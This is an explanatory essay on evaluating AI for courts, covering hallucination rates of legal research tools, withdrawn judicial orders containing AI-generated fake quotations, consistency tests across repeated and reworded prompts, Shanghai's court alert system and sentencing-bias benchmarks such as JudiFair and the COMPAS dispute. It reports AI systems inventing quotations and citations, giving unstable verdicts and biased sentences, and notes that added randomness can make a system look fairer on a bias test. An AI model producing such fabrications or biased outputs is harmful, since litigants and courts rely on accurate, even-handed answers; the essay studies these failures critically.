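Companies selling retrieval tools claimed to have largely or entirely eliminated hallucinations. Magesh and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, tested this claim between March and May 2024. They wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so that they could not pick questions the tools were known to fail. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on a place or date, 22 contained a false assumption, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.

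The researchers graded every answer by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim, and as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave no source. Another grader independently graded 48 answers and agreed with the first grade 85.4% of the time.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
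| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | just over 1 in 6 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | about 42% | 25% | 1 in 3 |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 19% | 62% | just over 1 in 6 |

GPT-4 without any database hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to Tilwani and colleagues, so retrieval helped but did not come close to solving the problem. The last column also makes Ask Practical Law AI look better than it was, because the tool declined so many questions that it gave nearly as many hallucinated answers as accurate ones.

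The tools failed for different reasons. Poor search contributed to 47% of the hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI but only 20% of Westlaw's. Reasoning errors contributed to 61% of Westlaw's, often when the search had found useful documents. Better search alone would therefore have left most of Westlaw's errors in place. The researchers inferred these causes, because they could see which documents a tool had found but not which parts the model received.

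Lexis+ AI also presented a California rule on searching cars as good law and supported it by citing the decision that had overturned it. Looking up the citation in a database would not have caught the error, because the case exists.

Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions, so their rates do not estimate how often everyday answers were wrong. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* points out that the study also predates Lexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, and Westlaw's CoCounsel, released that August. Its figures are therefore best treated as a record of earlier products.

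### Newer tests

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), the newest independent test of the two big vendors, covers the narrow task of surveying states' unemployment insurance laws. It tests the vendors' tools for surveying state law on 1,647 yes-or-no questions, based on a comparison that lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend six months preparing every year. Westlaw's tool answered 58% of the questions correctly and Lexis's 64%. The reported error counts imply that the right answer to more than half of the questions was "no", so a program that always answered "no" would have scored between 55% and 60%, about the same as Westlaw's tool.

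The two tools made opposite mistakes. Westlaw's tool found 91% of the provisions on the Department's list, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong. Lexis's tool found only 29% of them. STARA, a research tool that some of the same researchers helped build, reached 83%.

The answer key also had gaps. Afane and colleagues checked 181 provisions that STARA had reported and the Department had not, and found that STARA was right about 135 of them. Correcting the key raised STARA's accuracy to 92%. The researchers did not recheck all the commercial tools' answers this way, so those tools' scores may be somewhat too low. Westlaw's score is probably not much too low, because on three questions that the researchers examined closely, only 5 of its 47 apparent false alarms turned out to be right.

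A broader test was more favourable to some other products. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) put 200 research questions from law firms to ChatGPT and three specialist tools, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, in July 2025. ChatGPT scored 80% for accuracy and the specialists 78% to 81%. The specialists scored six points higher on average for citing valid and relevant sources. Every AI product beat a group of lawyers working without generative AI on an overall score that combined accuracy, sources and presentation. But the lawyers wrote shorter answers and may have lost points for leaving out details on the graders' list.

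The questions also specified which jurisdiction to search, which removes a common source of error. Scores fell by 14 points on average when a question involved more than one jurisdiction. Vals AI has a business relationship with at least one of the vendors, and vendors could withdraw before publication. The market leaders did not take part, as Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes.

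Neither study tested CoCounsel's answers to research questions, though courts already use it. National Law Review reports that Sarah Smith, a judge in Illinois, uses it to research the law and to test rulings against earlier cases. In April 2026 a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, according to beSpacific's *“Hallucinations” by West and Lexis AI?* (2026). One brief is not enough to estimate an error rate, but it shows that work prepared with a specialist legal product still needs checking.

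### Two withdrawn orders

In July 2025 two US federal judges withdrew orders after lawyers in the cases pointed out errors. Senator Charles Grassley then asked whether AI was involved, and that October both judges explained what had happened in letters to the head of the federal courts' administration.

When Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against CorMedix, his opinion misstated the outcomes of cases and contained fake quotations, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*. In a letter, Neals (2025) writes that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for the research, against a chambers policy that was only verbal. Drafts there normally go through several reviews and a citation-checking tool, but this one was put on the public record on 30 June before any of those checks. A defence lawyer reported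 the errors on 22 July, and Neals withdrew the opinion the next day.

In Mississippi, a law clerk to Judge Henry Wingate used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft a temporary restraining order. On 20 July, the clerk's early draft also went onto the record without the usual review, and a corrected order replaced it three days later. Wingate (2025) calls the cause "a lapse in human oversight". The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use* lists the errors in the two orders together, including misquoted state law, references to people who had no part in the case, and fake quotes attributed to defendants.

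Quotation matching would have caught the false quotations from cases and statutes. Catching the misstated outcomes would have required a support test, and finding the people who did not belong in the case would have required comparing the draft with the case file, which no legal database contains. But both chambers already had a checking procedure, and nothing prevented a draft from reaching the public record without going through it. These details come from the judges' own letters, neither of which traces a particular error to a particular AI output.

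Neals has since issued a written ban on generative AI, which was previously unwritten, and tightened his review. Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft and attaches a printout of each cited case. The printouts will expose an invented case at once and make a misdescribed one easier to spot. A reviewer can still overlook a misdescribed case, and the printouts won't include contrary cases that nobody cited.

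### Why missing cases are hard to detect

Software can confirm that a case exists by finding one matching record, but to confirm that no contrary case exists, it would need a complete collection of the binding decisions and a correct reading of every one that might apply.

The same difficulty arises even when claiming that a single citation is false. The test by Liu and colleagues included 132 genuine citations that CourtListener's lookup did not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 65.9% of them. GPT-5 looked for other evidence more often and flagged 25%.

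A contrary case may also use different words from the question. Suppose five decisions go against a draft, and a search has a 90% chance of finding each one. If the misses are independent, the search will overlook at least one of the five 41% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵). But misses tend to cluster. In the test by Afane and colleagues, two of the 40 types of question accounted for 24 of STARA's 69 misses. This was largely because states phrase those rules in very different ways and a keyword filter had discarded some of the rules.

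An omitted case is harder to detect than an invented one because the draft contains no citation to look up. A court can reduce the risk by searching separately for authority against the draft's conclusion and by comparing the draft with what each side has cited. The comparison works less well when a party has no lawyer and no access to a commercial database. Even after both checks, a software report can accurately state only that the search found no contrary case in a named collection on a given date.

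## Consistency: treating like cases alike

Someone can find an invented citation by checking a single judgment, but detecting unequal treatment requires comparing judgments. If a court evicts one tenant and spares another with the same arrears and the same explanation, each judgment may read well on its own. Testing an AI system for consistency therefore requires collecting many outputs and counting how often they differ where they should agree.

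### Counting changed answers

A tester can do this in three ways. In a repetition test, the tester enters exactly the same text several times. In a rewording test, the facts and the law stay the same while the phrasing or the order changes. A matched-case test uses different cases that are alike in every legally relevant respect, such as two tenants with different jobs and addresses but identical leases and arrears. Matched cases are the hardest to build, because a lawyer must first decide which facts are legally relevant. (Testers looking for bias use a version that changes only a personal fact, such as a name.)

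One formula serves for all of these tests. Pair up the outputs that should agree, then divide the number of pairs that differ (D) by the number of pairs compared (N):

share changed = D / N

Suppose a court enters each of four eviction cases into an AI system five times. The five outputs for each case make ten pairs. If four outputs for a case favour the landlord and one favours the tenant, 4 × 1 = 4 of its ten pairs differ.

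| Case | For the landlord | For the tenant | Differing pairs out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| D | 3 | 2 | 6 |

Ten of the 40 pairs differ, so the share changed is 25%. But the system gave conflicting answers in two of the four cases, so a critic of the vendor could truthfully report 50%. The 25% is closer to what a tenant wants to know, which is how likely a second run is to give a different result. The share of cases with conflicting answers also grows with the number of runs. If the rarer answer has a 2% chance of appearing in each run, the chance of seeing it at least once is about 10% in five runs and 33% in twenty.

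In a rewording test, the tester compares the answer to each original with the answers to its reworded versions. If three of twelve reworded versions get a different answer, the share changed is again 25%. Some of those answers might have changed without any rewording, so the tester needs to compare this share with the repetition result.

A program that evicts every tenant would score a perfect 0% on any test that measures how often irrelevant changes alter the result. Testers must therefore also change a fact that should matter, for instance by adding proof that the tenant paid, and check that the result changes.

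### The same question twenty times

In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) ran a repetition test on 500 hard questions drawn from US federal appeals court decisions in which one of the three judges dissented. OpenAI's o1 model condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side. It also changed the names, because the models under test had almost certainly seen the original opinions in training. The researchers then asked three leading models of 2024 which party should win, 20 times per question, with every available setting chosen to reduce randomness.

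| Model | Questions with conflicting answers | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.4% | 46.4% |

The researchers also tested o1 itself, whose randomness users cannot turn down, on 50 of the questions, and it gave conflicting answers to 14.

A legal expert read pairs of conflicting answers and found no unsound analysis. The answers differed in how they weighed the arguments. One question about commercial speech depended on whether a restriction went further than necessary. The same model reached different conclusions on that point, so it upheld the restriction in some answers and ruled against it in others.

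*Caveat Lector* (2024) similarly argues that if a question allows several legal approaches, some or all of the differing answers may be viable. This is a fair defence of a research aid, because a judge who sees both answers learns that the question is close. It is a poor defence of a system that decides cases, because the losing party might have won on the next run and could not learn this from the judgment. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme recall James Shull, a Virginia judge whom the state's supreme court removed from the bench after he settled a child custody case by tossing a coin.

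The rates are weak evidence about routine cases, since every case tested had already divided a panel of judges. When judges split 2 to 1, two of the three possible pairs disagree, or 67%. When a model answers 20 times, at most 53% of the pairs of answers can disagree, and only if the answers split evenly. By this measure the judges disagreed more than any model could have, but only because the researchers picked cases with dissents. However, a dissent is public and comes with reasons, while a court that runs a model once won't find out whether it would have answered differently on another run.

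### Why temperature zero does not fix the answer

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme set the three models' temperature to zero. Temperature controls how random a language model's choice of words is. The model computes a score z for each candidate word, and the chance of picking that word is proportional to e^(z/T), where T is the temperature. If there are only two candidates, with scores of 2.0 and 1.9, their chances are about 52% and 48% at T = 1, and 73% and 27% at T = 0.1. At zero, the software always picks the word with the highest score.

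That removes chance from the choice, but the scores themselves can still vary slightly from run to run because computers round numbers. For example, a computer that keeps only three digits adds 0.4 to 100 and rounds the result to 100. Adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds to 101. The sum depends on the order of the additions, and a language model performs an enormous number of them.

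The order may differ between runs because the provider splits the work among several processors, which are busier at some times than others. Different servers may also use hardware that rounds differently. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme offer these as possible causes but could not confirm them, because the companies keep the workings of their models secret.

When two candidate words have nearly equal scores, a difference in the last digit can change which one the model chooses, and every later word depends on that choice. The models in this test reasoned step by step before naming a winner, so a small early difference could grow over a long text.

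A court could get the same answer every time from the same input by running the model on its own machines and fixing the order of the calculations. But if the model scores two answers almost equally, an extra comma in a party's filing could change which one it gives. Rerunning the same text would not reveal this weakness, so the court also needs to try other wordings.

### The same case in other words

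In *Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*, Choi (2025) asked language models five legal questions, each in 2,000 different phrasings. The answers depended considerably on the wording, whichever model he used and however he extracted its answer. The legal scholars Hoffman and Arbel had earlier used 20 paraphrases and were optimistic about using models to interpret legal text. Choi's much larger sample of phrasings gives a precise picture of the five questions he tested, but they are a narrow basis for a conclusion about legal interpretation in general.

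*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 138 insurance disputes, each of which depended on how ordinary people would understand a term in the policy. The researchers presented the disputes in nine formats. One format asked whether the policyholder was covered, "yes or no", and another offered "no or yes". Others negated the question, asked for agreement with a statement, or swapped options A and B. The researchers recorded the probability that the model's first word would be "yes" or "no".

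Slight changes of format could lead the models to very different conclusions. Purushothama and colleagues add that a party with an interest in the outcome could exploit this by choosing the phrasing that favours it. The models' answers also correlated at best moderately with those of 1,338 American lay readers who had judged the same disputes. This weakens the argument of Kevin Newsom, the federal judge in the trampoline case, that models can predict how ordinary people use words because they train on everything from novels to comment threads.

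Some of the nine formats would confuse people too. If somebody asks "Is John not covered?", the answer "no" can mean that he is covered or that he isn't. Swapping the order of two options creates no such ambiguity, so a changed answer is harder to excuse there. Fourteen of the 15 models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, and the other was GPT-4, which dates from 2023.

In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) respond to experiments that favour asking models what a contract or statute means. They conclude that the models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers. The rewording results support this conclusion on questions of ordinary meaning, at least for the models tested so far.

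Nobody appears to have published results of these legal tests for models released in 2026. The nearest recent evidence comes from a general task in which a model reads two texts and picks the better one. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) reversed the order of the texts and counted changed verdicts. Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model, changed 32% of its verdicts, and four successive MiniMax models changed between 12% and 15%. Across eight models, the more accurate ones tended to change fewer verdicts (a correlation of −0.957). Today's best models are therefore probably more consistent than those of 2024, but their consistency on legal questions remains unmeasured. A judge who asks a model to compare two briefs should at least run the comparison in both orders.

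### Voting over repeated runs

A common remedy for unstable answers is to run the system several times and take the majority answer. Suppose each run has a probability p of being right, independently of the others. With five runs, the majority is right with probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

A majority vote over five independent runs is correct when at least three of the runs are correct. If each run has a 70% chance of being correct, the vote has about an 84% chance. A 30% chance falls to about 16%, and a 50% chance stays the same. Voting therefore makes the system's more likely answer in a case even more likely, which increases consistency whether that answer is right or wrong.

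The p in the formula is the chance of a correct answer in a single case, while a vendor's accuracy figure is an average over many cases. Suppose a system scores 70% on 100 cases. If it has a 70% chance of being right in each case, voting over five runs raises the expected score to 84%. But if it always gets the same 70 cases right and the other 30 wrong, all five runs give the same answer in each case and the score stays at 70%.

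The models that Yang and colleagues tested were much closer to the second situation. They measured the correlation, ρ, between the errors of repeated runs, which is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when the runs are always right or wrong together. In one set of comparisons, ρ was between 0.66 and 0.71 for the MiniMax models and between 0.94 and 0.97 for the Qwen3 models.

The corrected formula gives each case its own chance of success. These chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, with parameters α = p(1/ρ − 1) and β = (1 − p)(1/ρ − 1). When ρ is high, most cases are almost certain to go right or almost certain to go wrong. For p = 70% and ρ = 0.7, five votes raise accuracy only to about 71%, instead of the 84% expected from independent votes. The corrected formula predicted the accuracy of real votes to within two percentage points, while the formula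 that assumes independence was typically off by eight or nine.

Asking different models may not give a court independent votes. Yang and colleagues found that mixed panels also fell short of what independence would predict. On Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's legal questions, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each agreed with the court a little more than half the time. If their answers had been independent, they would have agreed with each other about 50% of the time, but they agreed 79% of the time. Possible reasons are that o1's summaries tilted each question towards one side and that the models learned from similar texts. A vote among them would often produce a comfortable majority that matched the real decision only slightly more often than chance.

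Voting across models helps against random variation, because that variation was mostly specific to each model. Only 24 of the 500 questions drew inconsistent answers from each of the three models. If the software reports the count, the judge can see from a 3–2 vote that the question is close.

### Similar-case search and alerts in Shanghai

Chinese courts try to keep outcomes consistent by comparing each case with earlier ones. Jia Yu, president of the Shanghai High People's Court, describes his city's system in *论数字法院* (On Digital Courts, 2024).

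Software first breaks old judgments and case files into data points, such as the claims, the disputed issues and the liability imposed. Shanghai's courts obtained more than 1.34 billion data points from filings and 4.83 million judgments and other rulings covering six years. A judge who notices a recurring problem then proposes a screening rule. Developers turn the rule into a program and run it on past cases, and the courts check each hit. If enough of the hits are genuine, the program is added to the case management system, where it runs automatically when a case reaches a certain stage, such as filing, hearing or closing. By June 2024 the city's courts had built 1,390 of these programs and embedded more than 320.

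Many alerts flag plain mistakes, such as several judgments on one accident that together exceed the insurance limit. Others are meant to make outcomes uniform. For dangerous driving, sales of counterfeit goods and rewards for employees' inventions, the software compares the new case with earlier ones and shows the judge how courts have handled typical cases. Alerts can go to the judge or to the court's leadership. Judges must respond to them within a set time, and developers use the responses to revise or withdraw alerts that appear too often or are too rarely useful.

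As a hypothetical example of the deviation warnings in the 2022 opinion of China's highest court, suppose a system holds sentences for 1,000 drivers with similar alcohol levels and records, and flags any draft sentence outside the middle 90%. If new cases resemble the old ones, it will flag about one sentence in ten even when every judge decides well. One of those sentences may be for a man who was driving an injured child to hospital, which the data does not include. If judges respond by moving their drafts towards the middle, next year's comparison group will have a narrower range of sentences, and the system will start to flag sentences that it used to accept.

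Judges have reason to follow alerts about unusual sentences. According to Jia, a judge who ignores alerts, seriously violates the law or procedure, and causes a major error as a result can face disciplinary proceedings as well as correction of the case. A lawful departure from the usual sentence should not meet this narrow condition, but a judge cannot know in advance how a reviewer will classify the decision. Jia describes no similar consequence for a judge who follows a mistaken alert.

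Unusual leniency can attract attention. The Shanghai system identified lawyers whose clients received suspended sentences far more often than normal, put them on a watch list as a corruption risk, and sent court leaders instructions to review their cases closely. But a very good lawyer might produce the same pattern as a corrupt one.

No independent study appears to have measured whether alerts discourage justified departures. A court could test this by turning alerts on in randomly chosen cases and comparing how often judges with and without alerts depart from the usual outcome for reasons that are upheld on appeal.

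### How consistent are judges?

The results for AI are hard to assess without measuring people the same way. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. The magistrates could release a defendant on a personal bond, a promise to return that requires no payment up front, or demand a secured bond with cash bail.

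For each magistrate, the researchers fitted decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions (for example, whether the defendant is 24 or younger) that end in a prediction. Several trees can fit equally well, so they collected all the best small ones. They set aside the cases that none of a magistrate's trees predicted correctly, about 18% of the total. They read the records of 100 of these cases and traced each to a form error, events outside the county, or details the magistrate knew but the data lacked. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, a tree with at most five questions in a row matched at least 85% of the decisions in the remaining cases.

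This is weaker evidence of rule-following than it seems. The researchers removed the cases that fitted worst before measuring the fit. The magistrates also refused a personal bond in 82.5% of all cases, so a program that always predicted refusal would have scored nearly as well on the full set. Balanced accuracy, a fairer measure that gives both outcomes equal weight, was 82% for one magistrate and 93% for another.

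The more important step was to apply each magistrate's trees to the other magistrates' cases. The trees for Judge 16 were wrong in about 6% of that magistrate's cases, but far more often in two colleagues' cases. The trees for Judges 4 and 9 gave opposite predictions for 94% of defendants aged 24 or younger. Some pairs were closer. For example, the trees for Judge 2 worked about as well on Judge 3's cases as on Judge 2's own.

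Manchanda and colleagues also ran a matched-case test, pairing defendants with similar charges, ages and other recorded features. Two similar cases had the same result about 76% of the time before the same magistrate and about 55% of the time before different magistrates. The share changed in the formula above was therefore about 24% within a magistrate and about 45% between magistrates.

The researchers call 55% close to random guessing, but the right baseline is unclear. Two decisions drawn at random from a set with 82.5% refusals would match 71% of the time (0.825² + 0.175²). The lower figure of 55% suggests that the matched pairs had a different mix of outcomes from the full set. The gap between 76% and 55% is better evidence. Facts missing from the data would lower both figures, but they could explain the gap only if different magistrates tend to hear different kinds of case.

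These figures do not show whether an AI system would be more consistent than the magistrates. GPT-4o's 43% is the share of hard appeals on which any of its 20 answers contradicted another, which is a different measure on a different task. To find out, a court could run the system on the same matched pairs.

### For and against uniform decisions

In Harris County, a defendant's freedom seems to depend partly on which magistrate is on duty. Using a single program for every case would remove that dependence. Kieffaber et al. (2025), in *LLMs Are Bad Judges. So Use a Classifier Instead*, argue that a judge's highest aim is "amendable consistency", meaning that like cases get like answers and that people can change the rule when it is wrong. Their product, Arbitrus, is a classifier, a program that assigns inputs to categories. They ran a small version of Choi's test on it themselves and report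 that it was perfectly consistent.

The main objection is that a uniform system repeats its mistakes everywhere. Suppose a new statute is unclear, and any reader has a 20% chance of misunderstanding it. If 100 judges read it separately and decide ten cases each, about 200 of the 1,000 cases will go wrong. If one program decides them all, the expected number of errors is still 200, but there is a 20% chance that every case will go wrong and an 80% chance that none will.

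Kieffaber et al. can reply that one amendment to the program corrects every later case, whereas a new precedent has to reach 100 judges. This is an advantage once somebody has noticed the error, but courts often notice errors because judges disagree. The US Supreme Court's own rules make resolving conflicts over federal law an important part of its work, and fewer conflicts would arise if every lower court used the same program.

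Uniformity is most valuable where errors can be found without comparing judges' decisions, as with a miscalculated deadline that either party can recompute. It is riskier where only another judge's different reading would expose the mistake. Courts could preserve some disagreement by having judges decide a random sample of cases without seeing the program's answer. The same concern applies to a system's general approach to law. Posner and Saran call GPT-4o a formalist judge, and if a single nationwide system shared that formalism, it would affect every litigant.

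Zhang and Xu (2025) raise a different objection in *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making*, that more consistent AI is not necessarily more accepted. They argue that people value consistency in technical tasks but expect a judge to respond to their individual circumstances. They cite one survey in which 79% of lawyers used language-model tools and another in which 96% of respondents thought that having AI represent clients in court "goes too far".

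The claim is plausible, but this evidence does not test it. The surveys compare tasks, and people may reject an AI advocate for reasons unrelated to consistency. Zhang and Xu also cite the error rates of legal research tools as evidence about sentencing recommendations. They assume that language models are highly consistent, but the 2024 models were not highly consistent on hard legal questions. A direct test would be to show people rulings from several AI systems, tell them how often each system changes its answer, and ask which rulings they would accept.

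## Bias: how it is measured and how far it can be corrected

A system can be consistent and still be biased. If a program adds three months to the sentence of every defendant from another province, running the same case repeatedly will not reveal the bias. Testers look for bias in two ways, and a system can pass one test and fail the other. In a counterfactual test, they change one fact that should not matter and run the case again. In a group comparison, they compare how often the system errs for different groups of real people.

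### Changing one fact in a real case

*LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) applied counterfactual testing to sentencing, using a test called JudiFair. *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* (2026), a survey, describes JudiFair as the first large-scale test of its kind, though the test covers only Chinese law.

Hu and colleagues started with 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and listed 65 characteristics that should not influence the sentence. Some describe the defendant or the victim, such as gender, ethnicity or savings. Others concern the procedure, such as the judge's age or whether the court broadcast the trial online. Together the characteristics have 161 possible values, such as male, female and non-binary for gender, which gives 177,100 versions of the cases (1,100 × 161).

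Each version of the case states the value in one sentence, for instance that the defendant has no savings, and is otherwise identical. The researchers told the model to act as a judge proficient in Chinese law and to return the offence and the sentence in months. The model saw only one version at a time, as a court would, so it could not compare two defendants and even out their sentences.

A characteristic that is irrelevant to one offence can be relevant to another. A public official's job is part of what makes taking a bribe a crime, so the researchers left out such offences when they varied the defendant's occupation. When they varied the victim's age, they left out victims under 18 and over 60, because Chinese law lets age affect the sentence in those cases. Without these exclusions, the test would count correct applications of the law as bias.

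### Inconsistency, bias and unequal error

JudiFair has three measures. Inconsistency is the share of judgments for which the sentence changes when the characteristic changes. If p is that share for characteristic l, and w is the number of usable cases for it, a model's overall score is a weighted average:

Inconsistency = Σ wₗpₗ / Σ wₗ

This score counts even a change from 60 to 61 months. As in a rewording test, some of the changes are only random variation.

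Bias is a shift in one direction across many cases. Random changes push some sentences up and others down, so they tend to cancel out in a large sample. The researchers estimated the shift with a regression, which fits the coefficients α and β to the data:

ln(S + 1) = γ + Σ αⱼTⱼ + Σ βᵢDᵢ + ε

S is the sentence in months. Tⱼ is 1 for versions with value j of the characteristic and 0 for the others. Dᵢ is 1 for every version of judgment i, so βᵢ accounts for whatever is particular to that case, such as the amount stolen. αⱼ therefore measures only differences between versions of the same case. The constant γ is the starting level, and ε is what the equation does not explain.

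Because sentence length is on a logarithmic scale, a coefficient α corresponds to a percentage change of e^α − 1. GLM 4 Flash, a small Chinese model, had an α of −0.118 for defendants with no savings, compared with defendants who had a million yuan. Its sentences for defendants with no savings were therefore about 11% shorter, or roughly seven months less on a five-year term.

To measure unequal error, the researchers use the absolute difference between the model's sentence and the real one as the equation's dependent variable. A model can be biased without unequal error. For example, if the real sentence was 150 months and the model gives men 100 months and women 200, it is wrong by 50 months for both.

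The third measure, unequal error, can partly repeat the bias result. A changed version of a case has no real sentence of its own, so the researchers had to compare the model's sentence with the one the actual defendant received. If a model is generally too harsh, any characteristic that lengthens its sentences also increases its error. Models with more bias would therefore be expected to have more unequal error, as they did.

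### What JudiFair found

Hu and colleagues ran 15 of their 16 models at temperature zero, and 14 of these showed significant bias. They counted a value as biased if chance alone would produce an effect that large less than 10% of the time. Each model had 96 values to compare against a reference value, so chance should produce about ten false findings per model. The 14 models each had between 19 and 39 values that counted as biased.

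| Model, at temperature zero | Inconsistency | Biased values | Mean error in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 4 | 17.3% | 39 | 48 |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 8B | 10.2% | 33 | 57 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 14.0% | 30 | 62 |
| GLM 4 Flash | 7.5% | 26 | 73 |
| DeepSeek R1-32B | 55.1% | 22 | 46 |
| LFM 40B | 58.8% | 12 | 111 |

The text of the study puts average inconsistency at over 15% and, immediately afterwards, at around 18%. But the 15 models in its results table have a mean of 20.6% and a median of 17.3%. The mean drops to 15.0% only without DeepSeek R1-32B and LFM 40B, which both changed more than half of their sentences.

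The models' sentences differed from the real ones by an average of 65 months, and the average error was 219% of the real sentence. A sentence that is too short can be wrong by at most 100%, so many must have been far too long. Errors of this size would rule out these models for sentencing even if they had no bias.

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) reports a much better result with suitable prompts. All the models it tested were closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges themselves were. But a program that always gave the average sentence would score perfectly on that measure while ignoring any good reason a judge had for departing from it.

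The more accurate models in JudiFair tended to have more biased values, with a correlation of −0.70 between mean error and the number of biased values. Hu and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off in which models that learn the patterns of real judgments also learn their inequities. *Judicial AI and the Irreparable Bias Problem*, a legal article, likewise argues that models trained on past judgments inherit their biases and sometimes amplify them.

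The explanation is plausible, but the correlation only weakly supports it. Much of the correlation comes from LFM 40B, which was the least accurate model and the only one without significant bias. Without that model, the correlation weakens to −0.42, which could easily be chance with 14 models. DeepSeek R1-32B was the most accurate model and had fewer biased values than most.

The number of biased values found also depends on how easy a bias is to detect. Raising Phi 4's temperature from 0 to 1 reduced its biased values from 39 to 12 but increased its inconsistency from 17% to 77%. The extra randomness probably hid the bias. A vendor could therefore make a system look fairer in such a test by making it less consistent.

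According to Hu and colleagues, the models' biases tend to mirror those that earlier research found in real courts. For example, the models usually gave shorter sentences to women and longer ones to defendants with household registration elsewhere. Individual models did not always follow this pattern. GLM 4 gave women sentences about 3% shorter than men's, while GLM 4 Flash gave them sentences almost 6% longer. For ethnic minorities, GLM 4's sentences were about 2% longer and GLM 4 Flash's about 9% shorter. A court that tests one version of a model cannot assume that a smaller version from the same family is biased to the same degree, or even in the same direction.

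Some findings are harder to interpret. GLM 4's sentences were about 7% longer when the file stated that a higher court was hearing the case. Higher courts hear more serious cases, so the model had probably learned a true statistical pattern. It was still wrong to use the pattern, because the facts of the crime were the same and the level of the court is not a reason for a longer sentence. Results for the judge's savings are also hard to interpret, because normal case files don't mention them and a model may treat their inclusion as a sign that they matter. That reaction would not occur in real use.

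The choice of cue affects bias tests in other fields too. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study by Tonneau and colleagues, who used 14.8 million prompts and found that different cues for the same group changed the models' answers in only partly overlapping ways. It also cites Vohra and Ravikiran, who changed only the names on applications for jobs, loans and medical care and found no significant difference in any of their 36 planned comparisons after correcting for the number of tests. Whether the model rated applicants or ranked them affected the results about as much as the names did.

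### Results for newer models

The models JudiFair tested were released between January 2024 and January 2025, and most are small or mid-sized. It tested DeepSeek V3, the largest model of known size, only at temperature 1, where randomness can hide bias. Newer models were not significantly less biased, but a single year of releases is weak evidence about the models of 2026. Nobody appears to have published JudiFair results for those models.

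The nearest substitute is *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026), which tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. The researchers wrote 697 scenarios on criminal justice, hiring, housing and three other subjects. Each scenario presents two people with identical qualifications or records but different demographics, such as a white man and a Black woman. Each model was asked what was likely to happen to the two people and, separately, what should happen.

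In the criminal-justice scenarios, the models almost never gave the two people unequal outcomes when asked what should happen, but four of the six often did when asked what was likely. These results are more encouraging than JudiFair's, but the test was easier because the model saw both people side by side and could tell that they differed only in their demographics. In a real case, the model would see only one defendant and could not make that comparison.

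A model used for judgment prediction is asked what a court is likely to do, so it may repeat the disparities of past sentencing even if it would treat the defendants equally when asked what is right.

Bias can also come from sources other than demographics. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested GPT-5 and three other models from 2025 for two human tendencies: seeing victims as more virtuous because they were wronged, and giving extra credit to people or institutions with prestige. Compared with people, the models were swayed less by prestige and more by victimhood. The study concludes that the models are not ready to assist judges, partly because their answers varied between runs.

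### Comparing groups: the COMPAS dispute

For risk scores, most of the debate has been about groups. COMPAS, which courts in several American states use, scores the risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that it was biased against Black defendants. The developer, Northpointe, replied that it was fair. (A separate challenge, in the Wisconsin case of Loomis, concerned the secrecy of its formula.)

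The two sides used different measures:

- The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of people who do not reoffend but receive a high score. ProPublica found that it was nearly twice as high for Black defendants as for white ones.
- The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of people who do reoffend but receive a low score. ProPublica found that it was only about half as high for Black defendants.
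- The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people with a high score who do reoffend. Northpointe showed that it was about the same for both groups.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, analysed ProPublica's data on 6,150 Black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida. She confirmed both sides' findings and showed that they are connected. In the data, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended within two years. When these base rates differ between two groups, an imperfect score cannot have the same positive predictive value, false positive rate and false negative rate for both.

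The proof takes only a few steps. Suppose a group has N people, and a share p of them reoffend.

1. The reoffenders with a high score number TP = pN(1 − FNR).
2. The people with a high score who do not reoffend number FP = (1 − p)N × FPR.
3. By definition, PPV = TP / (TP + FP), which rearranges to FP = TP × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
4. Putting the first two expressions into the third and dividing by (1 − p)N gives

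FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

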